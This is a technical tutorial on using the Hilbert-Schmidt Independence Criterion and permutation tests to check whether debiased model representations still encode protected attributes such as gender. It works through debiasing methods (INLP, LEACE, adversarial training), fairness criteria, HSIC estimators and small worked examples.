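# Using HSIC to audit whether debiased model representations still encode protected attributes

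## Debiasing a model and checking what its representations still contain

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures statistical dependence between two variables, each of which can consist of many numbers. It detects relationships that an ordinary correlation coefficient misses. In an audit of a machine-learning model for bias, one variable is a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which decisions should not improperly depend. The other is the vector of numbers that the model computes internally for each person. Debiasing is any change to the data, the training or those internal numbers that is meant to make the model depend less on the attribute. An HSIC audit checks whether the two variables are still dependent afterwards.

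### Representations and proxies

A model usually converts its input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes its answer from that list. Each layer of a neural network computes a new representation, so an auditor has to state which layer the numbers come from and, for text, which position.

An occupation classifier is a good example. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest. Their simplest representation has one entry per vocabulary word, which is 1 if the biography contains the word and 0 if it does not. A second averages word embeddings, which are vectors learned from large amounts of text so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. A third uses the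 internal state of a recurrent neural network. Later studies of the same biographies have used several hundred numbers from the last layer of BERT, a pretrained language model. Z denotes the representation, A the gender of the person described, Y the true occupation and Ŷ the predicted occupation.

These classifiers never received gender as a separate input, but names and pronouns reveal it. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore deleted first names, pronouns and titles, then trained a second classifier to predict gender from the remaining text. They balanced the sample by gender within each of 21 occupations so that occupation would not help predict gender. Accuracy was still 65.5% with the word-presence vectors and 68.2% with the recurrent network, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were among the strongest predictors, but so many words correlated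 weakly with gender that deleting all of them was not feasible.

Features that stand in for an attribute in this way are called proxies. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives the textbook example of the ZIP code, which correlates with ethnicity in the United States. Dropping the ethnicity column from a dataset does little good if the ZIP code stays in.

Proxies matter because a classifier can base its decisions on them. With names and pronouns left in, the word-presence classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it classified correctly. Deleting the explicit gender markers narrowed such gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but the correlation between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

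### How debiasing methods work

Linear projection deletes directions from the representation. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which starts by training a linear classifier to predict A from Z. For a two-valued attribute, the classifier uses a single direction, so removing every vector's component along that direction makes the classifier useless. Other directions usually still carry some signal about A, so INLP trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier beats guessing the majority group. For BERT's representations of the biographies, this took 300 classifiers.

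LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, gets there in one step. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear predictor of A can beat a constant guess exactly when every group has the same mean vector, which is the same as zero covariance between A and each coordinate of Z. This state is called linear guardedness. The method rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation with one another, projects out the part that covaries with A, and undoes the rescaling:

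r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − E[Z])

Here W is the rescaling matrix, W⁺ reverses it, and P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled data covary with A. Of all linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that achieve guardedness, this one changes the vectors least in mean squared distance. The guarantee is exact only on the data used for fitting (He, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Erasing the Wrong Thing*), so a check on fresh data is still worthwhile.

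Adversarial training changes the model itself. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) describes an early version for fairness. An encoder network produces Z, a predictor network computes Ŷ from Z, and an adversary network learns to predict A from Z. Training adjusts the adversary to lower its error and the encoder to raise that error, while keeping the predictor accurate. Edwards and Storkey found that the encoder gets weak gradients (the signals used to update its weights) if the adversary is too competent, and uninformative gradients if the adversary is not competent enough.

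A third family of methods makes the groups' whole distributions of Z look alike. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) adds a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the training objective. MMD measures the distance between the two groups' average features under a kernel, a function that scores how similar two data points are. With a Gaussian kernel, that distance is zero only if the distributions coincide. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) applies the idea to finished representations by learning a projection that makes the MMD between groups small. MMD is closely related to HSIC, so if training has already reduced MMD, an HSIC audit with the same kernel largely re-measures the training objective.

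*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes earlier nonlinear methods, including adversarial and distribution-matching ones, as offering only limited assurance that erasure is complete.

### The findings that made audits seem necessary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training can serve as its own audit, that is, whether a protected attribute is gone from a representation once the adversary can only guess it. Their models predicted either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user, and the protected attributes were race, gender and age. They balanced the data so that neither task correlated with any attribute. Even so, without debiasing, a classifier correctly predicted race from the sentiment model's representation 64.5% of the time.

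They then trained with an adversary, whose accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there. Next they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary and on the same data. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy from the sentiment model and 63.1% from the mention model, gender with 58.5% and age with 57.3%. On tweets not used in adversarial training, accuracy for race from the sentiment model rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and ensembles of adversaries reduced the leakage in some cases, but no setting eliminated it. These accuracies are modest, and adversarial training had removed much of the information. But the adversary's own accuracy did not reveal that some remained, because an encoder can learn to make one particular adversary fail while keeping the information.

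A year later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two well-known methods for debiasing word embeddings. Both methods defined a word's gender bias as its component along the direction from "she" to "he" and reduced that component drastically. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and clustered their debiased embeddings into two groups without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender association with 92.5% accuracy for one method and 85.6% for the other. A nonlinear classifier (a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel), trained on 1,000 biased words and tested on 4,000 others, predicted that association with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy, respectively.

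They attributed this to the distances between words, which debiasing had barely changed. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". HSIC is built on pairwise similarities, so it measures this kind of structure.

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated these diagnostics on their own method. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy on gendered words fell from 100% to 49.3%, while a small neural network still reached 85.0%. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, the type of classifier that had revealed remaining bias in the older methods, performed at chance. Because the two nonlinear classifiers gave opposite results on the same vectors, a clean result from a single tool should be treated with caution.

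### Uncorrelated, independent, conditionally independent

Much of the trouble comes from treating different statistical properties as one. Z and A are uncorrelated if their covariance is zero, which for a group attribute means that the average of Z is the same in every group. They are independent if the entire distribution of Z is the same in every group. Independence implies zero correlation, but the converse fails, as a one-number representation shows:

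- If A = 0, then Z is always 0.
- If A = 1, then Z is −1 or +1, each with probability one half.

The average of Z is 0 in both groups, so the covariance is zero and LEACE would remove nothing. Yet Z² equals A exactly. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) give a similar two-dimensional example in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, with four clusters of points, one per quadrant, and an attribute that no linear classifier can predict. They show that a four-class classifier with linear scores can identify the quadrant, and so reveal the attribute through its predictions. An occupation classifier also has many classes, so linear guardedness of Z does not by itself prevent Ŷ from revealing gender.

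Z and A are conditionally independent given Y if, among people with the same Y, the distribution of Z does not vary with A. This neither implies nor follows from independence over the whole population. Suppose A is gender, Y is occupation, most nurses are women, and Z records only the true occupation. Then Z depends on gender overall, but it is constant among nurses and so cannot vary with gender there. Z can also be independent of A overall but not given Y. Let A and Y be two independent fair coin flips, and let Z be 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. Z alone carries no information about A, but Z and Y together determine it.

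### Three fairness criteria

Fairness criteria apply to the model's outputs. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). For a classifier with many classes, *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) sums the absolute differences in prediction rates between groups over all classes. If most nurses are women, a perfectly accurate occupation classifier violates demographic parity.

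Equalized odds requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates across groups. The flawless classifier meets this requirement, but the surgeon classifier does not, because its true-positive rates differ by 16.5 percentage points between groups.

A classifier that outputs probabilities is calibrated by group if its scores match the outcome rates within each group. For example, among the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, about 70% should turn out to have the outcome.

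If Z is independent of A, then any Ŷ computed from Z alone is also independent of A, which gives demographic parity. If Z is independent of A given Y, equalized odds follows by the same reasoning. Calibration does not follow from either condition, and full independence can rule it out. A score calibrated within a group has an average equal to that group's actual outcome rate, but a score computed only from a Z that is independent of A has the same average in every group. Such a score can therefore be calibrated within every group only if the groups' actual rates are equal.

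If the representation Z is independent of gender, any classifier that uses only Z satisfies demographic parity, but the converse is false. A classifier can satisfy demographic parity even when Z contains a lot of information about gender, as long as it doesn't use that information.

### Presence, extraction and use

An auditor may therefore be asking any of three things. Is A present in Z? Can someone extract it? Does the model use it?

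A representation Z contains information about a protected attribute A if the two are statistically dependent. By this strict standard, Z will nearly always contain some information about A. Cerrato and colleagues prove that a deterministic network whose layers map distinct inputs to distinct vectors loses no information about A, whatever its training objective. The theorem does not cover networks that use rounding, added randomness or some common activation functions. The practical questions are how strong the dependence is and whether an audit can detect it with a sample of realistic size.

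Whether a protected attribute A can be extracted from a representation Z depends on the methods used to extract it. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell define a representation as guarded against a family of classifiers if no member of the family predicts A appreciably better than it could without seeing Z. Belrose and colleagues mention the extreme case in which Z encodes A cryptographically, so that Z contains the information but no feasible classifier could extract it.

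To show that a model uses some information, researchers normally have to remove it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Belrose and colleagues did this with part-of-speech information in BERT. Erasing it harmed the model's word predictions most at layer 11, although linear classifiers read parts of speech best from earlier layers. So a model does not necessarily rely on a property at the layers where the property is easy to read.

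HSIC directly addresses only whether the representations Z contain information about the protected attribute A. It compares the pairwise similarities in Z with those in A, without training a classifier or intervening on the model. Concluding from a high value that someone could extract the attribute, or that the model discriminates, requires further evidence.

### Who can run the audit

Calculating HSIC requires the representation Z and the protected attribute A for the same sample of people. The organisation that holds the model can record Z. If the weights are open, anyone else can too, by running their own labelled examples through the model. An outsider who sees only the outputs of a closed model can test them for demographic parity or equalized odds, but cannot compute HSIC on the representation.

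When representations are shared without the attribute labels, the recipient has to trust that the debiasing worked. He and colleagues study a case in which a hospital releases debiased vectors computed from chest X-rays. The hospital has the attribute labels, but an honest recipient gets only the vectors and the diagnoses. Cerrato and colleagues describe a set-up in which a trusted regulator holds the sensitive data, produces the debiased representations and measures what sensitive information remains in them.

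Protected-attribute labels often limit the audit. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred a binary gender from pronouns. The race labels in Elazar and Goldberg's tweets were predicted from each author's location and choice of words, so their classifiers may have recovered dialect as much as race. A lack of labels is a poor excuse for not auditing a model already debiased with INLP, LEACE or an adversary, since fitting any of these methods requires labels.

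## How HSIC measures dependence

Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues introduced HSIC in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005). HSIC measures covariance between large sets of features computed from each variable, whereas ordinary covariance uses the variables themselves.

### From covariance to kernel features

The covariance of two numbers Z and A is the average of (Z − E[Z])(A − E[A]), where E denotes an average over the population. With groups of equal size, four people are enough to represent the one-number example from the previous section:

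Z = (0, 0, −1, 1), A = (0, 0, 1, 1)

The mean of Z is 0 and the mean of A is ½. The four products are 0, 0, −½ and ½, so the covariance is zero.

When Z and A are vectors, the covariances between each coordinate of Z and each coordinate of A form a cross-covariance matrix C. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) interprets C by projecting Z onto a unit vector u and A onto a unit vector v. The projections have covariance uᵀCv, and its largest possible value is the largest singular value of C. The next singular value is the largest covariance available from directions orthogonal to the first pair, and so on. The sum of the squared singular values measures the total linear dependence and equals the sum of the squared entries of C.

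For the four people above, this total is zero, but the covariance between Z² and A is ¼, so an auditor who computed C from (Z, Z²) would find the dependence. With several hundred coordinates, though, nobody knows in advance which squares, products or other functions to include.

Kernels make it possible to include a very large number of them at once. A kernel k(z, z′) gives the similarity of two points and equals the inner product of their feature vectors, φ(z) and φ(z′). For single numbers, the kernel zz′ + (zz′)² is the inner product of (z, z²) and (z′, z′²). The Gaussian kernel is

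k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is the bandwidth, the distance scale on which similarity falls off. For single numbers and σ = 1, its features are exp(−z²/2)·zⁿ/√(n!) for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. No computer could store that list, but the inner product of two such lists is just the exponential above. HSIC needs only the inner products.

### Witness functions and the definition

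Each kernel also defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It contains weighted sums of similarities to fixed points, such as f(z) = 3k(z, z₁) − 2k(z, z₂), and the limits of such sums. The space is called "reproducing" because the inner product of a function with a point's features equals the function's value at that point: f(z) = ⟨f, φ(z)⟩. So every function in the space is linear in the features, even if it is strongly curved in z.

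Let l be a kernel for A, with features ψ(a). The cross-covariance operator C is the infinite-dimensional counterpart of the matrix above, with φ(Z) and ψ(A) in place of Z and A. For any f and g from the two function spaces, the covariance of f(Z) and g(A) equals ⟨f, Cg⟩. HSIC is the sum of the squared singular values of C:

HSIC(Z, A) = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

The σs here are singular values, not bandwidths. The largest, σ₁, is the maximum covariance between f(Z) and g(A) over all functions f and g of norm one. The pair that achieves this maximum are called witness functions because they reveal the dependence. A plot of f(Z) against g(A) shows a roughly linear relationship that a plot of Z against A may not show. The limit on the norm keeps the functions smooth. Akbari and colleagues explain that without it, one could find wildly varying functions that covary in a finite sample even though Z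 and A are independent.

In *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence*, Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues (2005) proposed a related measure, the constrained covariance, which uses only σ₁. HSIC adds up all the patterns of dependence, so its value does not show how many there are or which is strongest. For an attribute with two groups, there is only one pattern, as the derivation below shows, so HSIC equals the square of the constrained covariance.

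Nobody has to calculate singular values to get HSIC. Let (Z, A) and (Z′, A′) be two people drawn at random. Then

HSIC = E[k(Z, Z′)·l(A, A′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)]·E[l(A, A′)] − 2E[k̄(Z)·l̄(A)]

where k̄(Z) is the average similarity between Z and everyone's representation, and l̄(A) is the average similarity between A and everyone's attribute. The first term is large if people with similar representations tend to belong to the same group. The other two subtract the part that would be there anyway. If Z and A are independent, all three expectations equal the same product and the total is zero.

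HSIC is also the squared MMD between the real population of (Z, A) pairs and an imaginary population in which each representation is paired with a random person's attribute. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2012) uses this as its definition of HSIC.

### When zero means independence

Two variables Z and A are independent exactly when f(Z) and g(A) have zero covariance for every pair of bounded continuous functions f and g. *Discussion of: Brownian distance covariance* (2010) uses this theorem to motivate kernel measures. Whether an HSIC of zero establishes independence therefore depends on how rich the two kernels' function spaces are. With linear kernels, these spaces contain only linear functions. An HSIC of zero then implies independence if Z and A are jointly Gaussian, but not in general, as *Nonparametric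 Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) points out.

A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean features. Szabó and Sriperumbudur (2017), in *Characteristic and Universal Tensor Product Kernels*, list the Gaussian, Laplacian, B-spline, inverse multiquadric and Matérn kernels as examples. A kernel that depends only on the difference z − z′ is characteristic exactly when its Fourier spectrum covers all frequencies. If the spectrum left out a band of frequencies, two distributions that differed only in that band would have the same mean features. A Gaussian kernel meets this criterion at any bandwidth because its spectrum is also Gaussian and never reaches zero.

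Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues proved that HSIC is zero if and only if the variables are independent, provided that the data lie in a bounded, closed region and the kernels are universal. A kernel is universal if its function space can approximate any continuous function. Gretton (2015) showed in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* that a weaker condition is enough for the usual kernels that depend on z − z′. Each kernel only has to be characteristic for its own variable.

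Zero HSIC guarantees independence only if both kernels are characteristic. Gretton's counterexample places points uniformly on a circle around the origin, with a characteristic kernel on the horizontal coordinate and a linear kernel on the vertical one. The coordinates are dependent, but the vertical coordinate averages to zero at every horizontal position. As a result, no function of the horizontal coordinate covaries with the vertical one, and HSIC is zero.

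The kernel on A also has to be chosen carefully in an audit. The natural choice for race or sex is the same-group kernel, which is 1 if two people belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. It is characteristic because its mean features are the group shares, which determine the distribution. Numbering five ethnic groups from 1 to 5 and applying a linear kernel would be a mistake, because HSIC would then detect only differences in the average group number. A linear kernel does work for two groups coded 0 and 1, because the mean of such a variable determines its distribution. For age in years, a Gaussian kernel is suitable.

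The theorem applies to the whole population. In a finite sample, the estimate is almost never exactly zero, and a significance test determines whether it is large enough to count as evidence of dependence.

### Estimating HSIC from a sample

For n people, let K be the n × n matrix of similarities k(zᵢ, zⱼ) and L the matrix of similarities l(aᵢ, aⱼ). Let H be the centering matrix, which has 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Multiplying by H on both sides subtracts row and column means. The standard estimate is

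trace(KHLH) / n²

In practice, one centers L, multiplies it entry by entry with K, sums the results and divides by n². *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues) uses this form. Other papers divide by (n − 1)², including *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026), which uses HSIC to train fair classifiers. With 1,000 people, the two results differ by 0.2%.

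This estimate is biased upwards, mainly because each person is perfectly similar to themselves. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues calculated its average when Z and A are independent. For kernels with k(z, z) = 1, it is

(1 − average similarity in Z) × (1 − average similarity in A) / n

With two equal groups and the same-group kernel, the second factor is ½. A debiased representation that was independent of gender would therefore give an HSIC estimate of up to about 0.0005 in a sample of 1,000, and up to about 0.005 in a sample of 100.

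Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, give a formula without this bias. Set the diagonals of K and L to zero, call the results K̃ and L̃, and compute

[ trace(K̃L̃) + S(K̃)·S(L̃) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·S(K̃L̃) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

where S(M) is the sum of all entries of M. The cost is the same, about n² operations. An unbiased estimate has to fall below zero some of the time when the true value is zero, so a slightly negative HSIC in an audit report is not an error.

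Song and colleagues also showed that, for non-negative kernels that never exceed 1, the estimate lies within 8√(ln(2/δ)/n) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. This bound is too loose to be much use here. For 10,000 people and 95% confidence it is 0.15, while the largest possible HSIC with a Gaussian kernel and two equal groups is 0.25.

The same paper shows why the kernel should take the whole vector as input. In one experiment, the class depended on two of 22 coordinates through an exclusive-or pattern, in which neither coordinate is informative without the other. HSIC identified the right pair, even in small samples, when the search started with all 22 coordinates and discarded the least useful ones. It failed when the search started from single coordinates, as did correlation and mutual information computed one coordinate at a time. An audit that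 tested each coordinate of Z separately would miss this kind of dependence too.

### Two groups: HSIC as a rescaled MMD

Most audits compare two groups. Let p be the share of people with A = 1, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean features of Z in the two groups. The same-group kernel gives A the features (0, 1) for group 1 and (1, 0) for group 0. After subtracting the mean, these are (1 − p)·(−1, 1) and −p·(−1, 1), which lie along a single line. The cross-covariance operator therefore has just one nonzero singular value, and it works out as

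C = p(1 − p)·(μ₁ − μ₀) ⊗ (−1, 1)

where ⊗ denotes the outer product. The squared length of μ₁ − μ₀ is MMD², by definition, and the squared length of (−1, 1) is 2. Hence

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)²·MMD²

Panda, Shen and colleagues (2019) prove the sample version in *Nonpar MANOVA via Independence Testing*, although their printed formula has a sign reversed. Shuffling the labels leaves p unchanged, so HSIC and MMD give identical p-values in a permutation test. The choice between them matters only if someone interprets the size of the statistic.

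The factor of 2 comes from the kernel on A. Coding the groups as 0 and 1 and multiplying the codes gives a factor of 1, as in *Global sensitivity analysis for optimization with variable selection* (2018), and coding them as −1 and +1 gives a factor of 4. The derivation in *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2018) starts from a same-group kernel but omits the 2. These differences don't affect a test, but two auditors with the same data and the same kernel on Z can report values that differ by a factor of 4.

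If the kernel on Z is linear, the mean features are the mean vectors, so HSIC becomes 2p²(1 − p)² times the squared distance between the groups' means. LEACE already sets this distance to zero, so running a linear-kernel HSIC on the data used to fit LEACE would only confirm that the software worked.

With more than two groups, the same calculation gives a sum over groups. Each group contributes the square of its share of the sample, multiplied by the squared MMD between that group and the whole population. A group that makes up 2% of the sample has a weight of 0.0004, so it barely affects the total even if its representations are completely distinctive. Comparing such a group separately with the others avoids this problem.

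### The four-person example by hand

For the four people above, the mean of Z is 0 in both groups, so HSIC with a linear kernel is 0.

With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, similarity depends only on distance. It is 1 at distance 0, exp(−½) ≈ 0.607 at distance 1 and exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 at distance 2. MMD² is the average similarity within group 0, plus the average similarity within group 1, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. These averages include each person's similarity to themselves.

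- Within group 0, both values of Z are 0, so the average is 1.
- Within group 1, the average is (1 + 1 + 0.135 + 0.135)/4 ≈ 0.568.
- Between the groups, every distance is 1, so the average is 0.607.

MMD² is therefore 1 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.607 ≈ 0.355. Since p = ½, the factor 2p²(1 − p)² is 1/8, and HSIC ≈ 0.044.

Up to a constant multiple, the witness function is the average similarity of z to group 1 minus its average similarity to group 0. This difference is −0.393 at z = 0 and −0.039 at z = ±1, so it rises on both sides of zero, much as z² does. The gap between its two group averages is again 0.355.

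The HSIC value depends on how the Gaussian kernel is defined. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues write it as exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance, without the 2 in the denominator. With σ = 1, that version gives an HSIC of 0.097 in this example, more than twice the earlier value. If the four people are a sample from a larger population, the unbiased estimate is −0.026, even though Z² and A are perfectly related. Four observations are far too few for this estimate to be informative.

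Now suppose the distribution of Z within each group stays the same, but the groups are unequal in size. MMD² is still 0.355, but HSIC drops from 0.044 to 0.0057 if group 1 is a tenth of the population, and to 0.00007 if it is a hundredth. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, 14.6% of surgeons were women, so surgeons would have a quarter of the HSIC of an evenly split occupation with the same MMD. An auditor could easily mistake the lower HSIC for successful debiasing.

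Song and colleagues remove the effect of group shares by coding the labels as 1/n₁ for members of one group and −1/n₀ for members of the other, where n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes, and then applying a linear kernel. HSIC then equals MMD² divided by n², so reporting MMD² directly is simpler.

### Distance covariance and mutual information

Distance covariance comes from statistics and uses distances between people where HSIC uses similarities. Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that any suitable distance ρ defines a kernel, ½[ρ(z, z₀) + ρ(z′, z₀) − ρ(z, z′)], where z₀ is an arbitrary reference point, and that the squared distance covariance is exactly four times the HSIC computed with such kernels. In the four-person example, the squared distance covariance is 0.125. In practice, the two methods differ in their defaults. Panda and colleagues note that distance covariance software normally uses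 Euclidean distance, which has no bandwidth to set, while HSIC software normally uses a Gaussian kernel.

Mutual information measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about A, in bits. Like HSIC with characteristic kernels, it is zero only when Z and A are independent. In the example it is 1 bit, the maximum for two equal groups, because Z determines A. Rescaling Z, or transforming it in any other reversible way, can change HSIC but not mutual information, because HSIC takes distances into account. *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) describes this as incorporating a notion of geometry through the kernel. HSIC is also much easier to estimate, since mutual information generally requires estimating probability densities, which Song and colleagues call problematic for high-dimensional continuous data.

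### Normalised versions

Dividing by each variable's HSIC with itself turns the measure into something like a correlation coefficient:

HSIC(Z, A) / √(HSIC(Z, Z)·HSIC(A, A))

*The Exact Equivalence of Distance and Kernel Methods for Hypothesis Testing* (2018) normalises HSIC in this way, by analogy with distance correlation. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which researchers often use to compare the layers of neural networks, has the same form. With the standard biased estimates, the normalised value lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying either kernel by a constant does not change it, so the disagreement over factors of 1, 2 and 4 no longer matters.

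CKA still depends on group imbalance. For two groups, √HSIC(A, A) is 2p(1 − p), which cancels only one of the two factors of p(1 − p) in the numerator. CKA can also be below 1 when Z fully determines A. In the four-person example it is 0.38 because the Gaussian kernel is also sensitive to the difference between −1 and +1, which is unrelated to group.

The normalised cross-covariance operator (NOCCO) rescales the operator C itself, to C_ZZ^(−½)·C·C_AA^(−½), where C_ZZ and C_AA are the covariance operators of each variable's own features. Its singular values are correlations between functions of Z and functions of A, rather than covariances. In the example, a function that is 0 at z = 0 and 1 at z = ±1 correlates perfectly with A, so NOCCO is 1. However, a flexible enough function can correlate perfectly with A by chance in almost any finite sample. The estimate therefore needs a regularisation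 constant to penalise such functions, and the result depends on that constant. *Measures of Causality in Complex Datasets with application to financial data* (2014) uses a conditional version of the operator, which is analogous to partial correlation.

### Why raw values are not comparable

Layers of a network often differ in the typical size of their activations. The effect on HSIC is easy to see by multiplying Z in the four-person example by a constant while keeping the bandwidth at 1:

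| Z multiplied by | HSIC | CKA | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000009 | 0.004 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.38 | 1 bit |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1 bit |

The rule "group 1 if Z is not zero" recovers the group every time from all three representations, yet HSIC varies by a factor of about 20,000 across them. CKA also varies, but less. In this example, multiplying the bandwidth by the same constant as Z would remove the variation. Real layers also differ in their number of coordinates and the shape of their distributions, so no single bandwidth rule makes their values equivalent.

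HSIC values are also hard to compare between two models, or for one model before and after debiasing. INLP and other projection methods shorten the distances between people's representations. If the kernel bandwidth stays fixed, HSIC changes partly because the distances are shorter, but recalculating the bandwidth from the new distances means the two values come from different kernels.

HSIC values from different kernels have no common scale. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that a small HSIC limits how far a classifier can depart from demographic parity, but their proof is for linear kernels, and they train with a Gaussian kernel on Z. If the Gaussian HSIC is exactly zero, the linear HSIC is too, but a Gaussian HSIC of 0.01 cannot be inserted into the bound, because a difference in means that produces a small HSIC under a wide Gaussian kernel can be large in the units of Z.

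A reported HSIC value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both kernels, the bandwidth, the group shares, the sample size and the estimator. Even with these details, the meaningful comparison is with the value the same calculation gives when the attribute labels are shuffled.

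## Testing for independence and choosing the kernel

An HSIC estimate above zero is not by itself evidence of dependence, because even the unbiased estimate is positive in about a third to a half of samples of independent variables. An auditor needs a threshold that independent variables would rarely exceed. This threshold depends on the kernels, the sample size and the group shares, so no fixed number works for every audit.

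### The permutation test

If Z and A are independent, it is a matter of chance which label goes with which representation. Shuffling the labels then produces datasets that were just as likely as the real one. The permutation test compares the real estimate with the shuffled ones:

1. Calculate K, L and the HSIC estimate with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the people, leave the representations in place, and calculate the estimate again. K stays the same, and only the order of the rows and columns of L changes.
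3. Repeat step 2 until there are B shuffled estimates, for example 999.
4. Count the shuffled estimates that are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.
5. Reject independence if the p-value is at or below a level chosen beforehand, usually 0.05.

Adding 1 counts the real dataset as one of the possible arrangements. *Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing* (Zhang, Filippi and colleagues) describes a version without the 1, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. With the 1, the test wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time at any sample size. *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* (2016) proves this limit for an extension of HSIC to several variables. *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (2020) proves that the test eventually detects any fixed dependence as the sample grows, if the kernels are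 suitable.

The number of shuffles matters when the p-value is close to the significance threshold. With 200 shuffles, a true p-value of 0.05 can easily be estimated as anything from 0.02 to 0.08.

The four people in the running example can be split into two groups of two in three ways. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the real split gives an HSIC of 0.044 and the other two give 0.054 each. The real value is the smallest of the three, so the p-value is 1, even though Z² equals A exactly. No result from four people could be significant, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/3. With two equal groups, a p-value below 0.05 requires at least eight people in total.

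Repeating the same pattern until there are 400 people gives 200 with Z = 0 in group 0, and 100 each with Z = −1 and Z = 1 in group 1. The statistic is still 0.044, which was not evidence of dependence in the smaller sample, but the shuffled values now average about 0.0004. None of 999 shuffles would come close to 0.044, so the p-value is 0.001, which is strong evidence of dependence.

### The gamma approximation

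Each shuffle takes about n² operations, or 100 million for 10,000 people. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues proposed a shortcut that needs no shuffling. In large samples of independent variables, n times the HSIC estimate behaves like a weighted sum of squared normal variables. The weights are hard to work with, so they replaced the sum with a gamma distribution that has the same mean m and variance v. Its shape parameter is m²/v and its scale is v/m. The mean is the bias formula given earlier, and for large n the variance is approximately

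v ≈ 2·HSIC(Z, Z)·HSIC(A, A) / n²

In the 400-person example, m is 0.00038 and the standard deviation is 0.00041. Under the gamma distribution, the 5% threshold is about 0.0012, far below the observed value of 0.044.

Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues found that the gamma test and a permutation test with 200 shuffles performed identically on vectors of up to four dimensions, though the permutation test required about 100 times as much computation. They also tested whether English paragraphs from the Canadian parliament were statistically dependent on their French translations, using a kernel that compares sequences of ten characters. With ten pairs of paragraphs, the permutation test found the dependence every time, while the gamma test never did. They suspected that the gamma test failed because each paragraph was far more similar to itself than to any other in the kernel matrix. A Gaussian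 kernel with a small bandwidth produces the same kind of matrix from learned representations.

Zhang, Filippi and colleagues also point out that nobody has proved the gamma approximation consistent, so the permutation test is the safer default for an audit. For samples too large for that test, they offer estimates of HSIC that need less computation because they use blocks of data or a limited number of random features. These performed comparably in their simulations. *A Permutation-Free Kernel Independence Test* (2022) develops another statistic that avoids shuffling. It also describes an older shortcut for distance covariance as quite conservative, so an audit that used it would pass too many models.

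### What breaks the test in an audit

The permutation test assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that under independence every reassignment is equally likely. This assumption fails when the data contain several records per person. All of a person's records carry the same label, and their representations usually resemble one another. Shuffling record by record assigns different labels to the same person's records, which never happens in the real data, so the shuffled HSIC values are too low.

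The 400 rows in the last example could have come from four people with 100 identical records each. Shuffling labels across records would still give a p-value of 0.001, but shuffling them across people would give 1, because there are again only three splits. The correct procedure is to shuffle labels across people, giving all of a person's records the same label, or to keep one record per person.

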